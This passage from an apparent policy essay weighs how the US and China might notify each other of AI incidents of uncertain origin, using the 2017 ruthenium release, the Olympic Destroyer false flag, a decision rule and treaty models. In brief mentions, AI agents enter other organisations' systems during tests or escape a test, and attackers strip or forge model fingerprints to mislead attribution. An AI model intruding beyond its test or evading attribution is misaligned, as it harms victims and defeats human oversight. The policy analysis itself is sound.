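A government can therefore remain uncertain by not ordering a search, unless the treaty also covers what it should have known. The second premise is strongest for open-weight models and stolen copies, where there may be no records to search.

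### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

The third premise, that nobody can show silence to be a breach, has been tested in nuclear law. On 2 October 2017 an Italian laboratory told an informal network of European radiation laboratories that it had found ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that forms when atoms of nuclear fuel split, in the air over Milan. Laboratories in Austria, Norway and the Czech Republic reported it the same day.

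Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues (2019), in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, later compiled more than 1,100 measurements of the air and about 200 of fallout on the ground. The highest reading in Europe, from Romania, was about 176 millibecquerels per cubic metre of air, or roughly one radioactive decay every six seconds in that volume. This was harmless but very odd, because nobody had detected ruthenium-106 in the global atmosphere since Chernobyl. A damaged reactor would have released many other substances too, but the ruthenium arrived almost alone, so it more likely came from a plant that reprocesses spent fuel or a factory that makes radioactive sources for medicine and industry.

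On 7 October the IAEA asked 43 countries for their measurements and any known source. Two days later, authorities in the Russian regions of Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk ruled out a release there. All the countries sent data, and none declared an accident.

European institutes used weather records to work out where the cloud had come from. The French nuclear regulator, ASN, reported in its information notice *Detection of traces of ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France* that every simulation gave the southern Urals as the most probable origin but could not be more precise. The Mayak complex, one of the largest nuclear sites in the world, is in that area. In neighbouring Kazakhstan, scientists denied that their facilities were the source, and the energy minister ordered a survey of land near the Russian border, the Eurasian Research Institute reported.

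### Russia's denial

Russian officials contradicted one another in public. On 20 November the national weather service reported that a station near Mayak had recorded ruthenium at 986 times the usual level, according to the AFP report *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017). That figure is less informative than it seems, because Masson and his co-authors point out that air normally contains no detectable ruthenium-106 to compare with. The next day Rosatom, the state corporation that owns Mayak, denied any incident. According to The Moscow Times' *Radiation Levels Well Below Limits, Russian Agencies Say* (2017), the Environment Ministry accused the weather service of an "incompetent evaluation". If a duty to notify depends on what a state believes, it is unclear which agency's belief should count.

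In a statement published by Rosatom, Mayak argued that the highest readings came from Romania and Slovakia, some 3,000 kilometres away, and that an accident in reprocessing would have released dozens of other substances. In December officials suggested that a satellite with a ruthenium battery had burned up on re-entry. Evidence has since weakened all of these arguments. Masson and colleagues ruled out a Romanian source and thought the purity of the ruthenium fitted a late stage of reprocessing. Several space organisations told them that no satellite had gone missing.

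A Russian institute set up an international commission, which met twice in 2018. *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*, a statement by the European nuclear regulators' group ENSREG, expresses regret that the commission reached no joint conclusion on the source. The regulators had asked about taking on-site measurements but received no positive answer.

Better evidence came from air filters in Vienna. In *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (2020), Hopp, Zok and colleagues measured the stable isotopes of ruthenium, whose proportions in spent fuel depend on the type of reactor and how long the fuel was in it. Four filters from before and after the episode contained ruthenium in its natural proportions. In the filter running when the cloud passed, the proportions differed by tens of per cent, which no natural process could explain. They matched spent fuel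 from a VVER, a Russian design of civilian power reactor, and not fuel used to make plutonium for weapons. Mayak routinely reprocesses fuel from one common type of VVER. Hopp and colleagues concluded that Mayak was the most likely source, and noted that no country had accepted responsibility.

### Whether anyone proved a breach

Russia was a party to the 1986 convention, and ASN thought it required the country of origin to come forward. But in the same notice, ASN found that the ruthenium had no consequences for health in France or elsewhere in Europe. Under Article 1, a state has to report a release only if it could be of "radiological safety significance for another State". Russia could therefore admit that the ruthenium came from Mayak and still argue that it had no duty to notify. In 2019 Rosatom maintained that there had been "no reportable events" at its plants, according to The Week's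 *Russia refutes report that nuclear accident caused 2017 radiation cloud* (2019). That wording fits both a denial that Mayak was the source and an argument that the release did not have to be reported, though Rosatom also said that inspectors had found no trace of an accident.

One could reasonably reply to the second defence that the convention covers releases that "may" matter abroad, and that in the first hours nobody at the plant could have been sure the cloud would be harmless by the time it crossed a border. French experts estimated that food within a few tens of kilometres of the source could have exceeded European safety limits. These points could support a decent legal argument, and the convention provides for arbitration or a case before the International Court of Justice unless a state has opted out. As far as the public record shows, nobody tried either.

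The third premise holds in this case, but it needs a correction, because Russia's silence did not keep the release secret. Its neighbours had their own instruments, and within weeks they knew roughly where the ruthenium had come from. Within three years they had strong evidence about the plant. The other side's evidence is the best objection to the premise, and in 2017 it was very good, but it arrived too late to be of use in an emergency. The last traces of the cloud had gone by the end of October, three weeks before the Russian weather service published its readings. In its October report, quoted by the volunteer radiation-monitoring group Safecast, the IAEA had found "no specific event or location" for the release.

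More accurately, then, nobody can prove a breach in time, and even that is true only if the duty is triggered by ownership. Albania's duty in the Corfu Channel case depended on what it knew about its own waters, not on who had laid the mines. If Russia had owed its neighbours a warning about any unusual radioactivity its stations detected, the weather service's readings would have been strong evidence of a breach.

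Silence should be even harder to challenge after an AI incident than after the ruthenium release. Few countries reprocess nuclear fuel, and investigators could use wind data to trace the ruthenium back towards its source. Thousands of people may be running a popular open-weight model, and a stolen copy leaves no similar physical trail. If Hopp and colleagues are right about Mayak, somebody at the plant presumably knew about the release, whereas in the Chengdu case a government might be honestly ignorant. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell honest ignorance from a cover-up, which helps governments that are hiding something and hurts those that aren't.

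### What a warning costs

If Washington told Beijing that an American model might have attacked a hospital, the news would probably leak, and headlines would describe American AI attacking Chinese patients. The hospital's lawyers could use the warning in a claim against the developer. A detailed message could also expose American intelligence sources. Washington would face these risks immediately, while most of the benefit might go to hospitals in another country.

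However, a government that fears being mistaken for an attacker has a strong reason to speak early. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University made a similar point about the American proposal in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). He said that agreed contacts and procedures could help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis, especially where the danger is miscalculation. Without them, a government that wants to speak may not be able to reach the other side. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

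Fear of being misread does give a state a reason to notify, but that reason is strongest when the victim already has a suspect. If an agent that looked American shut down a hospital in Chengdu, Beijing would have good reason to suspect an American agency, so Washington would gain by explaining. If an agent entered and left a Chinese network unnoticed, a warning from Washington would create the suspicion it was meant to prevent. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered during tests in 2026 had noticed nothing until the company told them. A government whose agent had gone unnoticed might well wait to see whether anyone complains.

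### A rule for deciding whether to notify

A simple rule shows how doubt and cost combine. It is only an illustration, since no government puts numbers on such things. Let *p* be the probability, in the government's own estimation, that the model is its own. *L* is what the government gains from a warning if the model is its own, *F* is the cost of a mistaken admission if it is not, and *K* is the cost of disclosure in either case. The expected value of notifying, compared with staying silent, is:

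*pL* − (1 − *p*)*F* − *K*

The government notifies if this is above zero, which is the same as saying:

*p* > (*F* + *K*) / (*L* + *F*)

With *L* = 10, *F* = 4 and *K* = 2, the threshold is 6/14, or about 43%. The government would therefore notify at 91%, the earlier figure for a provenance match when nobody is trying to mislead the investigators. It would stay silent at 36%, the figure when operators are hiding and forging fingerprints.

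Neither decision changes if the government has a duty to notify whenever the model is more likely than not its own. At a 91% probability that the model is its own, the government would have sent the warning anyway, and at 36% the duty does not apply. The duty matters mainly when the government is fairly sure the model is its own but has strong reasons not to disclose.

| Change to the example | Threshold | At 91% | At 36% |
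| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43% | Notifies | Stays silent |
| The warning would expose a valuable intelligence source (*K* = 7) | 79% | Notifies | Stays silent |
| The source is even more valuable (*K* = 10) | 100% | Stays silent | Stays silent |
| The government gains 2 by speaking, whoever owns the model, because the other side might otherwise take it for the attacker | 29% | Notifies | Notifies |
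| If the model is its own, silence carries a 50% chance of a penalty worth 10 | 32% | Notifies | Notifies |

The last two changes correspond to the best objections to the argument. The decision at 36% changes if the government has a moderate fear of being misread, or if there is an even chance that someone will prove its silence was a breach and penalize the government for it. In the ruthenium case, the chance of such a penalty turned out to be close to zero, and without it the threshold goes back to 43%. Letting governments warn without admitting ownership would reduce *F* and also lower the threshold.

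The rule ignores the fact that a government chooses its own estimate of *p*, and nobody else can check it. The same match on the same test gives 91% or 36%, depending on whether officials think someone forged the evidence. An official who wants to stay silent can justify it without hiding the test result by saying that forgery is a serious possibility, which it often is.

### Doubt as an excuse

A government under suspicion can also name another suspect without proving that suspect responsible, because it only needs to keep the question open until people lose interest. The Russian suggestions about Romania and the satellite kept the question open, whether or not the officials who made them believed them. Scientists then had to spend time ruling each one out.

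When an incident involves an open-weight model or a stolen copy, a government's claim that an unknown third party was running the model will often be true. But a government whose own agency had used the model would make the same claim. Blaming an unnamed third party is easy because nobody has to show that it exists.

A government can make the excuse more believable by giving details that others can check. In the ruthenium case, foreign experts' measurements at the Mayak site might have cleared the plant. After an AI incident, a developer could let a neutral examiner see when it noticed a theft, or which accounts were active at the time. Investigators are entitled to count a refusal as evidence, but it doesn't prove guilt, because companies have real secrets to protect.

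### The forged evidence at the Winter Olympics

Attackers can also create doubt about who is responsible. Olympic Destroyer, the program used against the Pyeongchang Games, temporarily paralysed computer systems before the opening ceremony and shut down display monitors, according to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018). The part of the program that deleted files contained what looked like a North Korean fingerprint.

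Microsoft's standard tools for building Windows programs usually leave a hidden record in the file, called a Rich header, of which tool versions the programmer used. *The devil's in the Rich header* (2018), published on Kaspersky's research blog Securelist, describes how analysts found a header identical to one in malware by Lazarus, a hacking group that many governments link to North Korea. SecurityWeek called it a 100% match and noted that the header appeared in no other files in Kaspersky's database.

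The analysts then found that the header did not match the program. The header listed the tools of Visual Studio 6, which dates from the 1990s, but the program contained code that only the 2010 version produces. The attackers must have copied the header from a Lazarus file. The analysts also found another version of the program, apparently compiled soon after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang, with a header that looked genuine. The attackers had probably been in a hurry and forgotten to forge it.

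Kaspersky's analysts noticed the match on 13 February, four days after the attack. They thought it "too good to be true" and did not publish an attribution. They showed good judgment and were also lucky to have access to an affected server and a second copy that the attackers had botched. Other companies had seen similarities with Lazarus and with Chinese groups. Researchers at Cisco Talos pointed out that attackers may get code from the same source, and that some deliberately copy another group's features. American authorities blamed Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, which they said had also used North Korean internet addresses. The British government's public attribution to Russia, which CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* lists among its references, came in October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack.

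A gang could make an attack look Chinese without forging anything, by running a Chinese open-weight model. Every provenance test would correctly identify the model, and investigators would go wrong only if they assumed that its operator was Chinese too. Imitating a closed American model would take more work, such as telling the agent to use that model's name or training another model to write like it.

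A false flag could also mislead the government it implicates. If a test matched the Chengdu agent to an American model and officials in Washington trusted the result, under the decision rule they would send a warning, admitting to somebody else's attack. After one such mistake, they would probably demand much better evidence before sending another. A forger might achieve more by making honest governments afraid to send warnings than by getting one of them blamed.

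Clear evidence for the wrong suspect is sometimes more dangerous than unclear evidence, because nobody sees a need to ask questions. This is a difficulty for the argument's conclusion, which rests on the assumption that misreading is most likely when the evidence is unclear.

### Hiding behind a more obvious suspect

Baliga and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why attackers benefit from one another's bad reputations. In their model, several possible attackers face one defender. The defender sees an imperfect signal, such as the location of a server or the style of some code, and decides whether to retaliate. The defender can make three kinds of mistake: seeing an attack that never happened, missing one that did, or blaming the wrong party. The cost of hitting an innocent party is set at 1, and *y* is the benefit of hitting the guilty one. If the defender thinks a suspect is guilty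 with probability *β*, it retaliates when:

*y* > 1 − *β*

An attacker weighs the benefit of an attack against how much the attack raises the chance of retaliation. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects that attacker more after every incident and suspects all the others less. The others then face less retaliation, so they attack more as well. Baliga and colleagues argue that deterring countries one at a time is a mistake, because ignoring a minor attacker also makes the defender less likely to suspect the major ones.

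The same reasoning suggests that the rivalry between Washington and Beijing protects criminals, because a gang in a third country can operate more safely when each government suspects the other first after an attack. If both governments reliably reported accidents involving their own AI models, an incident that neither had reported would look more like the work of somebody else, and the gang would lose some of that protection. Reliable warnings could therefore help governments attribute incidents other than the ones they describe. This is an extension of the theory and not one of its results, because the theory's model does not include notifications.

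In the model, attackers who can pose as someone else prefer, other things being equal, to imitate a party that is already aggressive, easy to detect and identify when it attacks, or easy to copy. This would make widely used AI models with a recognisable style attractive to imitate, especially those from a country the victim already distrusts. A Chinese open-weight model would suit an attack on an American hospital very well, because anyone can download the model itself.

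### When better evidence makes things worse

Baliga and colleagues show that some improvements in attribution deter attacks, such as reducing false alarms or catching more attacks whose perpetrators are easy to identify, but others can weaken deterrence.

In one example, the defender is Iran and the possible attackers are Israel and Saudi Arabia. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. It misses a third of each country's attacks. The Israeli attacks it detects always look Israeli, while half of the Saudi attacks it detects look Saudi and half look Israeli. Given how often each country attacks, an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli 76% of the time, so Iran retaliates. It also retaliates against attacks that look Saudi, since only Saudi Arabia produces those.

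Iran then buys better sensors and detects the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi could now easily be Israeli, so Iran stops retaliating after such attacks. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. This makes Iran less sure who launched the attacks that look Israeli too, and its confidence falls below 75%. Iran then never retaliates, and both countries attack whenever they can, even though Iran detects more attacks than before.

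In another example, the United States discovers a fingerprint, a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. When the code appears, the attribution is certain. But when an attack comes from North Korean servers without it, American officials are less sure of the source than they were before the discovery, and less willing to respond. In Baliga and colleagues' numbers, the chance that North Korea attacks rises from 25% to 33%.

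Fingerprints planted in AI models could also make a mistaken denial more convincing. If American developers marked all their models, Beijing might learn to trust the mark. An agent that seemed American but lacked the mark would then look like an imitation, even if it ran on a stolen American model from which the thief had removed the mark. Washington could then wrongly deny any connection and be believed. Fingerprints would still be worth using because they would help in many ordinary cases, but a missing one would not prove that the model came from elsewhere.

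The theory assumes that someone decided to attack after weighing the risk of punishment, but an AI agent that escapes from a test has no such plan. It also assumes that the defender knows how often each party attacks and how often each signal misleads. Nobody has these figures for AI incidents, so officials would be guessing in a crisis.

### Wrongful accusation

In 1998 the US Defense Department discovered that intruders were taking sensitive data from military networks. Investigators initially blamed Iraq, a sensible suspect because the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections there. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and Baliga and colleagues note that the United States even sent a strike team to the city. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel, and the mistake could have been catastrophic.

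Twenty years later, the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that it had detected what appeared to be Russian hackers trying to get into its voter database. The party's Michigan branch had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack. AI developers can cause similar confusion when their agents end up in other people's systems during tests, as happened in 2026.

A wrongful accusation also makes the next warning less likely. If Beijing publicly blamed Washington for an attack that turned out to be a gang's, American officials would expect to be blamed again the next time they reported anything, and *K* in the decision rule would rise. Accusers can be reckless with evidence partly because the accused can rarely prove its innocence. Washington, for example, could not prove that no American had ever run a particular open-weight model.

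*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), a shorter piece for policymakers by Baliga and his co-authors, recommends retaliating aggressively when an attack's origin is clear and holding back when it isn't. Their formal results partly support this. A defender that can commit in advance should respond more strongly to some kinds of evidence, but it may do better to respond less strongly when the evidence is particularly ambiguous. The advice concerns punishment, which can usually wait for an investigation, whereas a hospital that might be the next target needs to hear about the attack while it is still going on.

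## Ways to notify before the source is known

A hospital in Ohio that might be the agent's next target needs the addresses of the rented servers, so that it can block them, and some idea of how the agent got in. It can use both without knowing who trained the model. Beijing could have this information on the first day of the Chengdu attack. Several recent proposals, and a few older treaties on other subjects, suggest how Beijing could pass it to Washington while the source was still unknown.

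### A channel for technical facts

Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy have made the most developed proposal. They want the two governments to exchange technical information about what an AI system has done, through a channel that is "not a venue for attribution". The channel would also exclude intelligence sharing and debates about AI policy. Beijing could send the server addresses and the agent's commands without saying who it thought was behind them.

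Elmgren and Koh want a civilian channel because they think military contacts are more likely to break down in a political crisis. They suggest that the State Department could lead on the American side, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that the Chinese foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. Each side would then have officials who can speak for the government and technical staff who can interpret the evidence. They would also exchange routine messages between emergencies, partly to check that the line still worked. The existing line between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which is far too slow when an agent is moving between hospitals.

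This would be easy to accept because neither government would promise anything. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, similarly sees the September agreement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. She points out that it comes with no enforcement or verification. A voluntary channel makes it easier to notify, but a government could still keep an incident quiet without breaking its word.

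The proposal may also be too narrow for the Chengdu case. Elmgren and Koh count an event as an AI incident only if it endangers life or property in a way that requires "an urgent large-scale response". An attack on one hospital group might not meet that standard until it spread. Beijing could still send a message, but an official in Washington could reasonably file it as routine computer crime.

### Separating out hostile incidents

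Elmgren and Koh would use the channel for risks that both countries share, such as malfunctions and misuse by criminals, and leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other mechanisms. Sorting incidents this way requires some attribution, because officials must first judge whether a state was involved.

The word "clearly" removes much of this difficulty. Little is clear in the first hours after an attack, so nearly every incident would start in the channel, and officials would have to remove one only after investigators reached a firm conclusion. The rule also gives a sensible result for the espionage campaign Anthropic reported in 2025. Once Washington believed the Chinese state was running the operation, it would not have to brief Beijing.

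But the two governments may disagree about what is clear, and clear evidence can be wrong. The forged North Korean header in Olympic Destroyer looked like a perfect match until Kaspersky's analysts examined the rest of the program. If American officials had a similar match pointing to Beijing, they would take the incident out of the channel just when a conversation might have exposed the forgery. If they stopped replying after a week of exchanging technical details about an attack, Beijing would also conclude that the Americans now blamed it.

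A procedural test would work better than asking officials what they believe. An incident could stay in the channel until one government formally accused the other of being responsible for it. Suspicion alone would then not end the exchange, and the suspected government would not have to guess why the messages had stopped. The governments would also need another channel for the accusation. The military crisis line that the presidents discussed in September might handle some of these cases, but the Associated Press reported that the two sides had agreed only to sign a memorandum about it.

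### Reviewing the incident afterwards

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a later proposal from the same institute, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing body that would pass on warnings, agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up notification procedures and hold consultations after incidents. Its subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives.

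If officials know they will discuss the cause at a review six weeks after an incident, they have less reason to argue about it on the first night. Including industry in the review would also help, because a developer's engineers can explain their logs much better than a diplomat can. But the engineers might be reluctant to do so in front of a foreign government and, quite possibly, their competitors.

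Godek and Elmgren's model is the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They argue that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. But China cancelled the meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The meetings did not resume until April 2024, so a review due in that period would not have taken place.

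### Reporting unexplained incidents

The governments could go further and accept a duty to report serious incidents whose source they do not know, as in Article 2 of the 1971 agreement. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" on the 1971 model, which could also require advance notice of major training runs. One of its scenarios shows why the duty to report should not depend on who owns the system. China learns that an AI system built in a third country has begun accumulating money on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. Washington would badly want to know, but a duty limited to each country's own models would not require Beijing to call.

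Chinese researchers have suggested something similar. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), the deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University lists the events that the two governments should be able to discuss, including significant cyber events involving AI and large failures that affect critical infrastructure. She defines all of them by what happened, without reference to whose model was involved. She worries most that one government will mistake the other's technical failure for an attack and retaliate before it has time to find out the cause.

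The main drawback would be the number of notices. If Chinese hospitals, power companies and similar organisations suffered 1,000 serious intrusions a year, and AI agents carried out 100 of them, a duty to report every possible AI incident could produce 1,000 notices, 900 of them about intrusions that did not involve agents. If China instead reported only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect an agent, and that standard was met in 80% of the intrusions by agents and 10% of the others, it would send 170 notices, 80 of them about agents. If notices were also limited to intrusions that put lives at risk, and one in twenty did, the total would fall to eight or nine a year.

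These figures are invented, but they show that requiring severe harm can limit the number of notices more than requiring better evidence of AI involvement. But a severity threshold also screens out early warnings. If an agent had entered ten hospitals' systems and damaged none, the threshold would not be met, although that would be the best time to give notice. A trigger could cover such cases by treating signs that an attack was spreading as equivalent to a risk to life.

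A duty to report whatever a government learns would help intelligence agencies protect their sources. If Washington had to report only incidents involving American models, any notice it sent would reveal that the model was American. Under the broader duty, the information might come from a developer's logs, a security company or an American spy, and Washington would not have to say which. The more often notices came from developers' discoveries, the harder it would be for Beijing to tell which ones came from intelligence. Beijing would still wonder how the Americans knew what was happening on a hospital's computers in Chengdu, and it might guess correctly if the notice were very detailed.

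### Asking "is this yours?"

A victim's government could also ask the other whether it recognised the system. The 1971 agreement only allowed such requests, and the 1976 protocol added a duty to answer some of them. Other treaties set deadlines. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which both the United States and China have joined, a government must respond to another's request for clarification within ten days, with enough information to answer the concern. The International Health Regulations give a government 24 hours to make an initial reply when the World Health Organization asks it to verify reports of an outbreak.

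An AI version could combine a quick acknowledgement with a slower answer. Beijing would send the server addresses and times, Washington would confirm receipt within an hour, and American developers would search their records. Washington would then reply that a developer had found a match, that certain named developers had searched a stated period and found nothing, or that it could not or would not answer. It should not reply simply that the model was not American. Anthropic's first review of its tests missed the intrusion of January 2026, so a denial based on that review would have been wrong.

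Washington would need developers to cooperate, or the legal power to make them search. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, makes a broader version of this point about the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, through which Washington and Moscow exchange messages on arms control at any hour. Those centres worked because governments were reporting on their own weapons and already had the facts. In AI, private companies have the facts, and Al-Sayed argues that copying the centres would be pointless unless governments also regulated the companies.

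Elmgren and Koh concede that domestic reporting is underdeveloped but argue that waiting for it to mature could take too long. Their argument is the stronger one for warnings from a victim's government, since the Chinese government does not need an American law to describe an attack in Chengdu. But Al-Sayed is more convincing about replies to those warnings, because an official who cannot order a search can only forward the email and hope for a response.

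Answering would be most awkward when the truthful answer was yes and the operator was an intelligence agency. No government will promise to confess to espionage, so it would have to be free to refuse. But if governments refused only when they were guilty, every refusal would be a confession. American agencies face the same problem when citizens ask for secret files, and they deal with it by refusing to confirm or deny that the files exist, whether or not they do. Innocent governments would have to refuse some requests too. If guilty governments always refused and innocent ones refused a quarter of the time, a refusal would raise a 10% suspicion to about 31%:

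(0.10 × 1) / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.25) ≈ 0.31

That would protect the agencies, at the price of leaving a quarter of honest requests unanswered.

Governments could also use questions to collect intelligence. Beijing might send a few invented server addresses to find out how quickly American companies could search their records and how long they kept them. A genuine question puts the asker at risk instead, because it shows the recipient which parts of an intrusion the victim has noticed. If the recipient was the attacker, it would know what to change. Limiting the right to ask to serious incidents with evidence of harm would discourage invented requests, and replies could omit how the search was done. Neither measure would help much against a government that had itself attacked the hospital.

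A near miss in 2026 shows when a right to ask might be valuable, and how hard it would be to use. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) retells a CNN story that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Asking Beijing could have been the safest way to check. But American officers might not have believed the answer, and if the report had been true, asking would have given the crew time to throw the cargo overboard.

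The ship case was arguably itself an AI incident, since a model's error threatened serious harm. If ownership triggered the duty to notify, the United States might have owed China a notice, though the Pentagon seems very unlikely to have sent one voluntarily.

### First notices and corrections

Civil aviation has a good system for reporting accidents that nobody can yet explain. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, when an aircraft crashes abroad, the country where it came down must notify the operator's country and the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built. It must do so without delay, even if its information is incomplete. A preliminary report normally follows within 30 days and a final one, if possible, within a year. Reporting of AI incidents could follow the same stages, although investigators may not learn who designed an AI agent until the end.

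*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting and Incident Response* (2026), a set of workshop slides from NIST, the American standards institute, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reporting is a formal notice given within a fixed period, while information sharing continues in both directions. Staged notices would need both, with a deadline for the first message and a steady exchange afterwards.

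Each notice should give the sender's confidence as a number. American intelligence agencies use "likely" for anything from 55% to 80%, and a translator might easily choose a Chinese word that sounds more certain. The sender should also give separate figures for whether AI was involved, which model it was and who was operating it, because evidence about one may say little about the others. A first notice from Beijing about the Chengdu attack might read:

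> This is Notice 1, sent at 09:40 Beijing time, six hours after the first failure. An intruder has locked patient records at a hospital group in Chengdu. Surgeons have postponed operations and ambulances are going elsewhere. The attack is continuing. We put the chance that an AI agent is issuing the commands at 80%. We do not know which model it uses or who is operating it, and we have made no finding about any government. The commands come from rented servers in a third country. We attach their addresses and a sample of the commands. Please warn hospitals that may be at risk. Do any developers in your country have records of requests from these addresses since midnight? Please acknowledge this notice within one hour and send a first answer within 24 hours. We will update or correct this notice by 09:40 tomorrow. Neither this notice nor your answer is an admission of responsibility.

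A hospital in Ohio could use most of this immediately. Beijing reveals fairly little because it does not describe how the hospital detected the agent or what else its investigators have found. If the agent was using a hosted American model directly from those servers, the developer could look for the addresses in its logs. If the requests had gone through a reseller, the search might find nothing, which would have to be reported in a later notice.

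The sender does not have to name a company either. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) list seven choices in designing a reporting system, including whether to keep reporters anonymous. A government cannot be anonymous in a bilateral channel, but it could leave the developer's name out of the first notice. A company might report an incident to Washington more readily if it knew that the first notice to Beijing would not name it.

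Corrections would be politically damaging, as Washington would have found if it had passed on Anthropic's first explanation of its test incidents. A promise to update every notice would make corrections look more normal, but an official could still avoid embarrassment by calling everything 50% likely. The governments could discourage this in their reviews by checking whether claims that a sender had called 80% likely turned out to be true about 80% of the time. With eight or nine notices a year, they would need several years of data to tell.

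### Notice without admission

The last line of the sample notice is a no-admission clause. In an agreement, it would bar either government from using a notice or an answer as evidence that the other was responsible. Such clauses are common in other fields. Annex 13 makes prevention the sole purpose of an accident investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability. In England and Wales, under a 2006 law, an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence.

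The clause would change the sums in the decision rule. In the original example, the gain from a correct warning (*L*) was 10, the cost of a mistaken admission (*F*) was 4 and the cost of disclosure (*K*) was 2, which gave a threshold of (*F* + *K*) / (*L* + *F*), or 43%. If the clause lowers *F* and *K* to 1 each, the threshold becomes:

(1 + 1) / (10 + 1) = 2/11 ≈ 18%

The government would therefore report the case in which it puts the chance at 36%, where it previously stayed silent.

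| Effect of the clause | *F* | *K* | Threshold | At 36% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No clause | 4 | 2 | 43% | Stays silent |
| Lowers only the cost of a mistaken admission | 1 | 2 | 27% | Notifies |
| Lowers both costs | 1 | 1 | 18% | Notifies |
| Lowers the cost of a mistaken admission, but the notice would expose an intelligence source | 1 | 7 | 73% | Stays silent |

The clause does not have to work perfectly. With *F* at 1, the government would notify at 36% as long as *K* stayed just below 3. But the clause does nothing to hide an intelligence source, and when exposing one is the main drawback of notifying, the threshold stays close to the 79% it would be without the clause.

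The assumption that a clause would halve *K* is also optimistic. Governments can bind themselves not to quote a notice against each other, but they cannot bind foreign newspapers, and the hospital's lawyers could still take the notice to a Chinese court unless Chinese law excluded it. A 2022 US law keeps certain companies' cyber-incident reports out of evidence in American courts, so such protection is possible, but each country would have to enact it separately.

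A lower threshold would bring more mistaken notices. A government that reported a model when it saw only an 18% chance that the model was its own would be wrong about four times in five. This is acceptable if the recipient takes the stated probability into account, but it could be dangerous if the recipient ignores it and concludes that the model is American.

Al-Sayed raises a different concern, that channels between governments draw attention away from corporate accountability and obscure failures for which the developer is responsible. A no-admission clause could do this if it covered everything a developer told its government, because a careless company could then keep its records from the hospital by reporting the incident. The clause should protect the notice but leave the underlying logs available to any court that could otherwise order the company to produce them. That would probably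 make some developers slower to report, but otherwise patients in Chengdu would bear the losses for the sake of an earlier warning.

### Tests on request

After a first notice, Beijing might ask an American developer to test whether the agent's messages came from its model. The developer has the training data, model probabilities and examples needed for the best tests. But it also has an interest in the result, so Beijing would have little reason to trust a denial.

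Chemical weapons inspectors have a partial answer to this. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends the samples it collects to at least two approved laboratories, along with control samples whose contents it already knows. A neutral body could similarly give the developer the messages from Chengdu mixed with messages the body had generated using the developer's own model and competitors' models, without saying which were which.

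Suppose the Chengdu sample and five of the control samples come from the developer's model. To hide its involvement, the developer would have to deny the Chengdu sample and acknowledge the other five. If it could not tell the six apart, it would have a one in six chance of denying the right one, and otherwise the neutral body would catch it denying a control sample that its model produced. The method fails if the developer can recognise the real sample, for instance from its logs of the attack. It is also weaker if the test often misses true matches, because the developer could blame the test for a false denial.

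The neutral body could run the tests on an open-weight model without the developer. For a closed model, it would need the developer's help or confidential access, which few companies would give to a body that included their competitors' government. Even if everyone behaved well, a published result might show attackers which features identified them, and a developer that answered many requests would gradually reveal what its monitors could detect. The body could limit this by reporting only a probability and keeping the method secret, but the public would then have to take its conclusions on trust.

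Neither government has publicly proposed such a body, but there is some support for the work that would have to come first. Xiao suggests a joint technical group that would meet regularly and compare methods for evaluating models. She also wants the two countries' systems for marking and tracing AI-generated content to work together. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai says the two countries could exchange methods for tracing content, among other things. If their specialists had tried the same tests on the same models before an incident, they would at least know how often the tests were wrong.

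### Doubts about a formal channel

Some supporters of cooperation think that all of this asks for too much. In their Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue for a regular exchange of technical practices without negotiation. Each side would explain how it tests models and reduces their risks, and neither would do anything in exchange for a promise. They consider even a crisis management mechanism with agreed red lines too much to reasonably expect at this stage, though they would allow for a commitment to make contact in urgent cases.

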